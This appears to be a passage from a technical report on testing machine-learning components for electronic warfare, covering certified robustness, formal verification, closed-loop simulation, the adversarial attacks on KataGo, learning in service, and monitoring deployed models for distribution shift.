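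Some of the attacks on signal classifiers were much stronger than this. Sadeghi and Larsson designed a perturbation to work on any signal, and it had a tenth of the signal's power. The added noise also makes the signal much harder for the receiver to classify. If the signal has 256 values, noise with σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 8, so f has to recognise noisy copies with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 2 dB. To cover a perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power at the same bound of 0.9, σ would have to be about 2.5, and the noise would have about 16 times the signal's power.

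The guarantee is statistical. Each attempt at certification has up to a 0.1 percent chance of producing a false certificate, so 10,000 attempts could produce ten on average. The certified radius also grows slowly as copies are added. If every copy falls in the top class, 100 copies support a radius of 1.5σ and 100,000 copies support 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one large photograph. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the sampling result, reports that certifying 50,000 such images by sampling takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

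Giving an answer without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius. The operators of a hostile radar would benefit if a receiver declined to identify it.

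A certificate also applies only to the measure of size it was computed for. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates for changes of limited Euclidean norm with attacks that limit the change to each feature, and warns that the certificates don't cover all such attacks. If an attacker changes each of 100 features by 0.05, the norm of the change is 0.5, ten times what a certificate of radius 0.05 covers. In that study, between 59 and 82 percent of decisions had certificates, while fixed attacks failed on 91 to 100 percent of the inputs that the detector had classified correctly. The two ranges have different denominators, but part of the gap arises because the statistical bound is conservative.

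### Certificates for a whole distribution

The certificates so far assume a limit on the change to each input. An opponent might instead change a few inputs a lot and leave the rest alone. A distributional certificate covers this case by assuming a limit on the average change. It measures this change with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs from one distribution must move to produce another. The certificate gives an upper limit on the component's error rate for every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P, a set called a Wasserstein ball.

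Certified radii for single inputs are enough to calculate a simple bound on the error rate. Suppose a receiver misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test signals. Of the rest, 100 have a certified radius of 0.2 and 850 have a radius of 0.64. If the opponent may change each signal by at most 0.05, no certificate fails and the error rate stays at 5 percent. If the *average* change may be 0.05, the changes may total 50. Moving the 100 signals with the smaller radius to the edge of their radii uses 20, and the remaining 30 is enough to do the same to about 47 of the others. The error rate is therefore at most about 19.7 percent for any distribution in the ball around these test signals. Since the signals are only a sample from P, a claim about P needs an allowance for sampling error.

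The limit based on total variation distance became uninformative when an opponent added 1 to every signal value. A limit based on Wasserstein distance can still be informative after such a change, because that distance stays small if 1 is small compared with the signals.

For a change in the mix of radar modes, however, total variation gives a tighter limit than Wasserstein distance. Suppose the signals of modes one and four have a norm of 10 and are orthogonal, which puts them about 14 apart. Moving a tenth of all signals from mode one to mode four then gives a Wasserstein distance of about 1.4. A Wasserstein ball that large would also let the opponent push every test signal past that signal's certified radius, so the certificate would allow an error rate of 100 percent. The total variation limit for the same change was 13.75 percent.

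A verifier can also use a description of a shift that a neural network has learned. One group of questions in the competition combined an image classifier with a second network that generates slanted versions of handwritten digits. For 64 of the 72 questions, verifiers proved that the classifier was right for every version within a stated range, and they found counterexamples for the other eight. The proofs cover only the kinds of slant that the second network can generate.

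### Inputs outside the stated set

The four-mode radar shows the central limit of all these methods. If its operators program a fifth mode, the new signals may be far from every test signal, and a proof about small changes to modes one to four doesn't apply to them. A larger radius doesn't solve this, because a ball large enough to contain the new mode might also contain signals from civilian radars, for which the right answer is different.

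The opponent may also attack a part of the system that the proof leaves out. A proof about a network starts with the numbers that enter it, but those numbers come from an antenna, an amplifier and software that sorts pulses. Strong interference could overload the amplifier or make the software merge two radars' pulses, and the network would then receive an input far outside its certified set. Researchers can try to define the set in physical terms. In the competition, one group of questions concerned whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when its camera moves. The winner settled 99 of 100 questions, but the camera's movement was typically limited to a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree.

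For some inputs, nobody has specified the right answer. A robustness proof assumes that every input in the ball should have the same label as its centre. If the centre has the wrong label, the proof guarantees that the component will make the same mistake throughout the ball. A signal halfway between a hostile radar and a civilian one may have no agreed label at all. Engineers also can't use a verifier to prove that a component reports every hostile radar unless they can define "hostile radar" in terms of the signal's values, and if they could do that, they might not need a learned component.

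The sentence classifiers in the competition show how hard it is to define the set of inputs a proof should cover, even for familiar material. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted every version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. A classifier passed if it gave the right answer throughout the box. An attacker may find a rewording outside the box, and the proof does not cover it. The box also contains points that may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples could be harmless.

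### Where proof is practical

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends formal methods (mathematically rigorous analysis) as a supplement to physical tests. It argues that, where these methods apply, they give more confidence than tests because they cover edge cases that tests and simulations may never reach. They require specialist skills, suitable tools and a statement of the desired properties. They can also check the ordinary software around a learned component, for example whether one program's output has the format that the next one expects. The department is more doubtful about applying them to the training process, because a network's behaviour emerges from its data and no specification exists beforehand.

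Proof works best when a component has few inputs and each has a clear physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can therefore write rules for what the network should advise in a given region. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks with a limit of about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed the questions, some took days to settle and the runs for others never finished. The safety certificates for controllers have two to six inputs, and their proofs cover every state within fixed limits instead of small areas around test cases. A rule-based safeguard that can override a learned component may be even easier to verify.

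Engineers could design the aircraft's receiver so that its learned component receives three measurements (frequency, pulse width and pulse interval) instead of the raw signal. A verifier could then check whether the component reports the hostile radar for every frequency from 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz and every interval from 390 to 410 microseconds, across a stated range of pulse widths. Testers could read the result like an entry in a threat library. The engineers could widen these ranges until the proof fails, and might learn that the component still recognises the radar at an interval of 425 microseconds but not at 430. They would have to rerun the verifier after each retraining. Testers would still need trials to check whether the receiver measures pulses correctly in heavy signal traffic, and intelligence analysts would still have to establish which pulses the radar can send.

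## How is a component tested when it acts on its surroundings or learns in service?

Unlike a receiver that only listens, a jammer can affect the signals it picks up. When it transmits, the hostile radar may change frequency or mode in response, and the jammer then has to deal with the changed signal. A closed-loop test reproduces this cycle by letting the component's actions alter its next inputs. Some components also learn from those inputs during a mission, so they change along with their surroundings.

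### Why recorded signals fall short

Suppose an aircraft records a radar's signals for a minute while its old jammer uses technique A. Engineers later replay the recording to a new jammer, which switches to technique B after two seconds. A real radar might then have lost the aircraft and started a wide search, but the recorded radar keeps tracking because technique A had failed to stop it. The new jammer now receives signals that may be unrelated to its actions, so testers can't tell whether technique B worked or whether the jammer's later choices were good.

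Collecting more recordings doesn't help much. A jammer that chooses among five techniques ten times in one engagement can produce about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) different sequences, and each recording contains the radar's response to only one.

Recordings are still good for testing whatever happens before the jammer first acts, such as how quickly it identifies the radar. They can also work for a receiver that chooses which frequencies to listen to, because the radar doesn't react to being heard. If the recording covers the whole band, testers can play back whichever part the receiver selects.

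### Building a radar that reacts

*Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, proposes a test system for a receiver with learned components. The system combines real hardware with a digital twin, a software model of the equipment and its surroundings that engineers keep consistent with the originals.

In their design, a scenario generator moves the aircraft along a flight path past scripted radars and background transmitters. Models of these emitters describe each pulse, and a separate learned model adds waveforms unlike those of any known radar. Software turns the pulses into a digital signal and adds the delays, frequency shifts and reflections it would pick up on its way to the aircraft. The result goes either to the twin or to the real receiver.

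The twin may be able to run faster than real time and in many copies, so it suits training and large test runs. The real receiver runs only in real time, but it includes the effects of amplifiers, filters and mixers, which are hard to model. Engineers can also feed data directly into one learned component, which helps them locate a fault before they test the whole chain. They check the twin by recording signals at the aircraft's receiver during range flights, replaying them through the twin, and comparing its output with what the receiver did.

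Zurn and Arndt present a design without trial results. They call their receiver "essentially an open loop system" and expect jammers to be harder. In a 2022 assessment they cite, about 7 percent of the programmes that the Pentagon's operational test office oversees had built or planned a digital twin, and none had used one for operational testing.

For a jammer, engineers would have to add a model of the radar's own receiver and of the crew or software that controls the radar. Each cycle of the test would then have five steps:

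1. The simulated radar sends a pulse.
2. The jammer identifies the radar, chooses a technique and transmits.
3. The radar model combines the echo, the jamming and the noise, and calculates whether the radar can still track the aircraft.
4. The control model decides whether to carry on, change frequency, switch modes or go silent.
5. The radar sends its next pulse accordingly.

When the jammer is real hardware, the simulator has to run in real time. If the radar sends 1,000 pulses a second, the simulator has one millisecond per pulse to complete steps two to four. If the simulated radar takes longer to react than a real one would, the jammer faces an easier opponent and its score will be too high.

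### Scoring the effect as well as the label

Testers should record both whether a jammer identifies the radar correctly and whether it protects the aircraft, because either can happen without the other. The table shows invented figures for 200 runs.

| | Radar lost the aircraft | Radar kept tracking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Wrong label | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

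The recogniser's labels were correct 85 percent of the time, but the jammer achieved its purpose in only 70 percent of runs. It succeeded nearly as often when the label was wrong (67 percent) as when it was right (71 percent), so a better recogniser would probably add little. The engineers should look first at how the jammer chooses its techniques.

Testers also need to repeat the runs with the jammer switched off. If the radar loses the aircraft behind hills in 60 of those 200 runs, jamming raised the share of runs in which the radar lost the aircraft from 30 to 70 percent, and testers should attribute only the 40-point increase to it.

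In the lecture slides *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) describes a jammer that makes a similar comparison itself, checking the effect it observes against the effect it expected and adjusting its next action. In the abstract of another talk, Haigh asks for "automated closed-loop, multi-resolution testing" and for ways to test how effective a system's actions are. Multi-resolution testing would use simple models for many runs and detailed models for fewer. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) similarly argues that evaluators should combine evidence from models of different fidelity, because separate organisations now run separate test phases and have trouble pooling their results.

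An experiment outside electronic warfare illustrates why attack and defence need to run in the same loop. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), attackers and defenders of a humanoid robot revised their methods in turn. The defenders first checked the order of messages and whether reported positions were plausible, then added limits on accumulated drift. One later attack raised the robot's reported progress more slowly than the defenders' speed limit, and another kept false rotation readings below their alarm threshold.

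The robot reached its goal in all 16 runs without an attack, whether or not a defence was on. With no defence, 30 of 40 attacks disrupted the mission. With a defence, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those 30 attacks. It also failed in 16 of 30 runs against the other 10 attacks, which had not disrupted the mission when there was no defence. Some of those failures may have come from the defence's reaction to the attack, which testers would miss if they tested the attack and the defence separately.

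### Searching a simulator for sharp changes

A simulator can produce far more situations than anyone can run, so planners have to choose among them. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, the Johns Hopkins tool that Tate describes, adds simulated runs where its model predicts that performance changes steeply.

For illustration, suppose planners simulate a jammer at five distances from the radar.

| Distance | 10 km | 20 km | 30 km | 40 km | 50 km |
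|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the radar lost the aircraft | 5% | 10% | 85% | 90% | 92% |

Close to the radar, the aircraft's echo is too strong for the jamming to hide. The results change most steeply between 20 and 30 kilometres, so the planners add runs at 22, 24, 26 and 28 kilometres and get 12, 15, 80 and 84 percent. Protection therefore fails between 24 and 26 kilometres, and the planners can use scarce range flights there. They tested nine distances to find this, instead of the 21 needed at an even spacing of 2 kilometres.

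This method can miss failures. If the jammer also fails between 43 and 45 kilometres, the first five distances don't reveal it and the planners never look there. The score is flat across an area where the jammer always fails, so a search for steep gradients finds only the edges. Planners should therefore add some random runs and a direct search for low scores. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such search, MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly. It is fast because it doesn't have to train an opponent.

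### Why fixed opponents flatter a component

Someone still has to decide how the simulated radar behaves. If it follows a fixed script, the jammer may do well only because it suits that script. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks and can be exploited themselves.

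Rock-paper-scissors shows how a test against a fixed opponent can mislead. Suppose the test opponent plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, and a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always chooses rock averages 0.25 per game. A player who chooses uniformly at random averages zero and so looks worse. But an opponent who notices that the first player always chooses rock can win every game, while no opponent can gain an advantage on average against the second.

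Exploitability measures this weakness. For a set of strategies π, one for each player in a set N, it is

e(π) = (1/|N|) × Σ [max uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where uᵢ is player i's expected score, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over every strategy π′ᵢ that player i could switch to. It is the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best reply. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so e is 1. If both choose at random, e is 0.

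A computer can calculate this exactly for small games. For larger ones, testers freeze the component and train an opponent against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this method on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. The trained opponents eventually won more than half their games against agents from every training method compared. An agent trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player games.

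### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

The best-documented case is an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which plays far better than any human (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program searches ahead before choosing a move. The amount of search is measured in visits, or search steps, per move.

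The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. They trained a second Go program, the adversary, on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13 percent of what training KataGo had taken. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another adversary against KataGo with the new rule.

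The new adversary led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits, enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate is 10 percent.

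The adversary loses to human amateurs, so an ordinary rating would not have revealed the weakness. A Go expert among the researchers studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against two other strong Go programs, but people have beaten both with the ring attack.

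### What happened when developers repaired KataGo

KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and new adversaries beat all of them. The first, already used in later versions of KataGo, was training on more of these positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

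| Program under attack | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo with ring training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
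| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares in the last column include all the training of any earlier adversary the new one started from, so they overstate how much training an attacker has to add. To beat the May 2024 version of KataGo, the researchers started from the May 2023 adversary and trained it for only 293 more GPU-days. KataGo had trained for about 15,600 GPU-days in the meantime, though only a small fraction of its games started from ring positions. The extra training to beat the vision transformer took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the transformer itself.

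The defences did help KataGo, which after nine rounds beat every adversary it had trained against. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the defender has to see an attack before it can train against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirms that two of them are the same basic attack. KataGo still learned each variation almost separately, although an amateur can learn to stop them all.

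Repairs may be even harder in other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks agents in settings with several parties and reports that simply retraining those agents against fixed adversaries protected them poorly.

The Go attackers could play as many games against an exact copy of their target as their computing resources allowed. An enemy who has captured a jammer might do the same, but one who only meets it in combat cannot. In other respects Go favours the defender, because the rules are fixed and each player has a limited choice of moves. The results are therefore good evidence that a system with high average skill can still be exploited with few resources, but the win rates don't predict how often an enemy would defeat a jammer.

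They also suggest that after each repair, testers should train a new opponent against the repaired version and report its success rate and the compute used to train it. Testers should start some opponents from scratch or from an early stage of training. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary this way, and it found an attack unrelated to the ring that beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 percent of games at 512 visits.

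### Testing how a component learns

In all of these tests, the program did not change while the adversary learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defence might do better if it could update itself while attackers were still looking for a weakness. Learning in service would allow this, but the component in use would then no longer be the one that testers measured.

Haigh concludes that testers must validate the learning process rather than the learned model, because the model changes after deployment. Her slides draw on *Cognitive EW*, a 2025 book she wrote with Andrusenko. She argues that surprise is normal in radio environments, and that a rare radar mode may be lethal before a system has observed it several times. Her goals for a learning system include accuracy, how much data it needs, how quickly it learns, how well it generalises to surprises, how robust it is to variations in the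 data, and how well it performs over time.

When a component learns in service, the test covers both the starting model and the rule that updates it. One trial is a whole learning run, and its result can depend on which signals arrive and in what order. By the same calculation as for the 59 flights, 59 acceptable runs out of 59 would support a claim that at least 95 percent of such runs end acceptably. A thousand signals within one run would not support that claim, because they all share one learning history.

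### A protocol with withheld emitters

Haigh gives goals for such tests, but no step-by-step procedure. One could work as follows, for a component that has to report whether an emitter is hostile:

1. Testers take 20 emitters and withhold four from the developers. Some should resemble the other 16 and some should not.
2. They run the component on the 16 known emitters to get a baseline, with a frozen copy beside it for comparison.
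3. At a moment the component can't predict, they introduce one withheld emitter and let the component learn from whatever feedback it would have in service.
4. At intervals they save a copy of the component and test the copy on separate signals, so that the measurement doesn't teach the component anything.
5. They record how many examples and how much time it needs to reach a required score, then retest all the old emitters.
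6. They reset the component and repeat the run with other emitters, other orders and some misleading feedback.

The table gives invented results for one new emitter. It includes a compromise Haigh proposes, in which engineers train a deep network before the mission and let only its last layer learn during the mission. The required score is 0.80, and the component gets one usable example every three seconds.

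| Share of correct reports | Frozen copy | Last layer learns | Whole network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old emitters before, average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| New emitter at first | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| New emitter after 500 examples | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Examples needed to reach 0.80 | Never reached | 40 | 150 |
| Recovery time | Never reached | 2 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Old emitters after, average | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
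| Worst old emitter after | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The network that updates all its layers does best on the new emitter but loses much of what it had learned before. Which version has the best average depends on how common the new emitter is. The frozen copy does if the new emitter sends less than about 3 percent of the signals, the version that updates only its last layer does between about 3 and 53 percent, and the version that updates all its layers does above that.

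An opponent who can choose among all the emitters would pick the one on which each version scores lowest. The scores would then be 0.20 for the frozen copy, 0.84 for the version whose last layer learns, and 0.55 for the fully learning network. These figures apply only after learning, and in a one-minute engagement neither learning version reaches the required score in time.

With only 20 emitters, repeated runs are not fully independent, and developers will gradually learn which ones the testers tend to withhold. Testers should replace the withheld emitters regularly, for the same reasons they replace an overused test set.

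### When the opponent supplies the feedback

A jammer in flight receives no labeled signals, so it has to judge success from what it can observe, such as whether the radar stops tracking it. The radar's operators can mislead it by ceasing to transmit after a technique that failed, or by transmitting as if they were still tracking it after a technique that worked.

Suppose technique A really breaks the radar's track 70 percent of the time and technique B 20 percent. The jammer counts apparent successes and prefers the technique with the higher rate. If the operators disguise a share f of A's real successes as failures and the same share of B's real failures as successes, the apparent rates are 0.7(1 − f) for A and 0.2 + 0.8f for B. The two are equal at f = 1/3. Above that, B has the higher apparent rate, so the jammer learns to prefer it and its real success rate falls from 70 to 20 percent.

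A closed-loop test can measure this because the testers know whether the simulated radar has actually lost the aircraft. They can raise f step by step and report the value at which real performance begins to fall. They should also try starting false feedback only after a long period of accurate feedback, since a learner with accumulated counts may react differently from one that has just started.

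### Learn in service, or stay frozen?

All of this depends on a simulated opponent, which the testers can build only from what they know. A trained opponent can go somewhat beyond that knowledge. KataGo had been in public use for several years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before their adversaries did. But those adversaries trained in the real game, with its exact rules. An opponent in a radar simulator can use only the waveforms and tactics that the simulator's designers allowed, so it may find a new way to combine them but can't discover a capability they left out.

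The simulator will also differ from the field. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* notes that controlled test environments may fail to capture the complications of real operations. These differences matter more when something learns inside the simulator. A trained opponent may win by exploiting an error in the model of the jammer's amplifier, and a learning jammer may come to rely on a pattern in the simulated radars that real radars don't have. Testers should repeat the most important successes and failures on real hardware, and attribute any that don't recur to faults in the simulator. Zurn and Arndt consider it essential to check the twin against data from range flights throughout the system's life. They also report that some people in the electronic-warfare test community would rather spend the money on operational testing.

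Given these difficulties, freezing the component may be safer. Its test results still apply to the software in use, it can't lose its ability to recognize old emitters, and an enemy can't change it through the signals it receives. But a frozen component also can't learn to handle a new signal, so the opponent can keep using that signal. Haigh goes further and says electronic-warfare systems can't wait until after a mission to learn. That seems too strong as a general rule, since armed forces already reprogram threat libraries between missions. It is more convincing for an aircraft that has to survive its first encounter with a new mode, provided the component can learn within that encounter.

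A learning component's advantage over a fixed rule can depend on how long it has to learn. *When is Cognitive Radar Beneficial?* (Thornton and Buehrer, 2022) compares two versions of a simulated radar that shares a frequency band with a communications system. One version followed a fixed rule and transmitted in the widest part of the band that had been free a moment earlier. The other learned which choices caused the least loss. Over 10,000 pulse intervals (ten seconds at 1,000 pulses a second), the learning version's average ratio of signal to interference and noise was at least as good as the fixed rule's, and much better when the interference changed quickly and predictably. Over 300 intervals (0.3 seconds), the fixed rule did better if the interference changed slowly, because the learning version had too little time to catch up.

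This study's fixed rule was a simple one rather than a frozen learned model, and the communications system never reacted to the radar, so the results don't settle the question for a jammer with an active opponent. Thornton and Buehrer suggest that robust systems may combine fixed rules with learning. For example, a jammer could use its frozen model for every emitter it recognises with confidence and a learning copy only for the rest. The old test evidence would then still apply to familiar signals, as long as testers check that an opponent can't make a familiar radar look new.

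## Can monitoring after deployment catch an adversarial shift?

A component's owner needs to know when its test results no longer apply, whether the component keeps learning or stays frozen. A drift monitor checks a deployed component's inputs or outputs for signs of distribution shift. It can reveal many changes that opponents cause, but it works only on the data that reach it, and an opponent who knows about it can plan ways to evade it.

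### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The simplest monitors use a two-sample test, which measures how unlikely it is that two sets of data come from the same distribution. The owner stores a reference sample and compares it with a window of recent inputs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, uses the statistic

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of inputs with a value of at most x. If 30 percent of old signals and 50 percent of new ones have pulse intervals below 400 microseconds, D is at least 0.20. With a large reference sample and 100 new signals, unchanged data would give a D above about 0.14 only 5 percent of the time, so a monitor with that threshold would raise an alarm.

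Owners can also monitor what a component reports. Suppose the operators of the four-mode radar raise mode four from 5 to 20 percent of use and keep the other modes in the same proportions. The receiver's average detection probability falls from 0.9625 to about 0.905, below the required 0.95. Mode four's share of the signals in the receiver's detection log rises from about 3 to 13 percent.

A monitor might raise an alarm when at least eight detections in a window of the last 100 are in mode four. It would catch this shift in 96 percent of windows, and would raise a false alarm in 1.3 percent of windows if nothing had changed. At that rate, an owner who checks a new window every week has a 49 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

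Another kind of monitor trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time on inputs it was not trained on. For the receiver's log, the best possible classifier would label every mode-four signal "new" and the rest "old", and would be right about 55 percent of the time. On 1,000 entries held out from training, half of them old, guessing would score above 53 percent only about 3 percent of the time, so 55 percent is enough for an alarm.

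Larger windows of inputs make changes easier to detect but delay the alarm. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested several monitors on aerial photographs. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent when the photographs came from a different collection. Two-sample tests generally flagged more of the shifted windows when window size increased from 16 to 64 images, although one test did well even with 16.

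Methods that judge each image separately can respond within milliseconds, but they were much weaker. Given one familiar and one shifted image, they would pick out the shifted one 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When tuned to classify 95 percent of one kind of image correctly, they misclassified at least 83 percent of the other.

An alarm also doesn't show whether a shift is harmful. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and reports that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when used without information about normal variation, and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

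### What the receiver's log leaves out

The log understates the change in the radar's behaviour because it omits the signals the receiver missed. Out of 1,000 transmissions after the shift, it contains about 785 from the first three modes and 120 from mode four. If the owner knows the detection probability in each mode, they can divide each mode's count by that probability to recover the true numbers, 800 and 200.

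The owner can then estimate performance without new labels by weighting the stored test results for each mode by the corrected mix. This simple case of importance weighting gives the right answer, 0.905. Using the uncorrected log gives about 0.93.

The correction works only for modes that the receiver sometimes detects. If the operators moved a fifth of their transmissions to a new mode that the receiver always misses, the proportions of the modes in the log would stay the same. The only sign would be 20 percent fewer detections, which could also mean that the radar was transmitting less.

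Independent ground truth can reveal an adversarial shift. Suppose another aircraft with a different kind of receiver records 400 transmissions from the radar. At the old miss rate, the first receiver would have missed about 15 of them. With the new mix, it would miss about 38, far more than chance would explain. The recordings also show which signals the first receiver missed, and may contain the new mode.

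However, the second receiver must not share the first one's weaknesses. If it also detects only 60 percent of mode-four signals, but misses the rest for unrelated reasons, it records too few of them and the estimate is again about 0.93. If it misses exactly the same signals, the first receiver will appear perfect.

### Continuous checks with a limit on false alarms

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that an owner can check as often as desired. It responds to errors instead of changes in the inputs, so it needs the right answers for at least some inputs after deployment. The statistic is L_t, a lower confidence bound on the average error rate from the start of monitoring to time t. The owner also calculates U, an upper bound on the error rate in the original test data, and chooses a tolerable increase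 ε. The alarm rule is

L_t > U + ε.

The bound L_t has to hold at every moment, so it is wider than an ordinary confidence bound. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below a chosen δ, no matter how long monitoring lasts. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the average error rate has never risen by more than ε.

Suppose the receiver missed 3.75 percent of 10,000 test signals. With a δ of 5 percent divided equally between the two bounds, Hoeffding's inequality gives a U of about 5.1 percent. If the owner tolerates an increase of two percentage points, the alarm sounds once L_t passes 7.1 percent. After the shift, the true miss rate is 9.5 percent. Even a single check using Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3,300 labelled signals before the lower bound typically reached 7.1 percent. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that account for the variance of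 the errors and so require fewer signals.

The average can also hide a late change. If the receiver had processed 10,000 signals at the old miss rate before the shift, the true average would not rise by two points until about 5,400 more had arrived. An owner can address this by starting new tests regularly, but with so many tests, some will eventually raise false alarms. The owner therefore has to track the average time between false alarms instead of relying on δ.

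True labels are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the remaining inputs, then uses the few true labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the component is wrong on 6 percent of the unlabelled inputs according to the second model's labels. On the inputs with true labels, the second model's labels give an error rate of 5 percent, but the true rate is 8 percent. The correction adds this difference of 3 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 6 + 3 = 9 percent.

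In one experiment, the noise in the images increased gradually, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error passed the tolerable limit at step 600. The corrected method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A monitor without any labels never raised an alarm. These delays are long, given that the two methods with labels were allowed a fairly generous 25 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The corrected method assumes that the labelled inputs are a random sample of everything the component faces. True labels for only the receiver's logged signals would not satisfy this assumption.

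Harmful shift is harder to detect without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) reports controlled false-alarm rates for several kinds of harmful shift, but Zhang and colleagues point out that methods without labels depend on assumptions about the component's confidence scores that are hard to check.

A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and right answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) demonstrates this with fraud data. The experimenters relabelled fraudulent payments as honest until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6 to 0.2 percent, but left the payments unchanged. The monitor raised no alarm in any of five successive periods.

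### Turning an observed shift into a test

Once a monitor has found a shift, the owner can try to reproduce it on old data with known answers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to do this when the population may have changed, the software that records it may have developed a fault, or both. For example, customers may have become less active, or the software may be filling in zeros for customers who are as active as ever. The component receives similar inputs in both cases, but customers are more likely to leave only in the first.

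The method first uses records from the data pipeline to identify what has broken. Suppose ages are now missing for 60 percent of customers. The owner takes old, labelled customer records, deletes 60 percent of the ages, and fills the gaps as the live system does. The owner then weights these records so that the unaffected features have the same distribution as they do now. Running the component on the altered records gives an estimate of its current performance. Repeating the test with the ages restored shows how much a repair would help.

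Leest and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmark datasets and on three further cases: customers leaving a music service, loan defaults and trip durations. They simulated six kinds of fault, such as missing fields, outdated records and changed units. The table gives the average error, in hundredths, in the estimated F1 score when data were missing.

| How the test estimates current performance | 12 benchmarks | Music service | Loan defaults |
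|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 3.80 | 9.51 | 3.29 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 3.95 | 10.23 | 3.08 |
| Reproduce both | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

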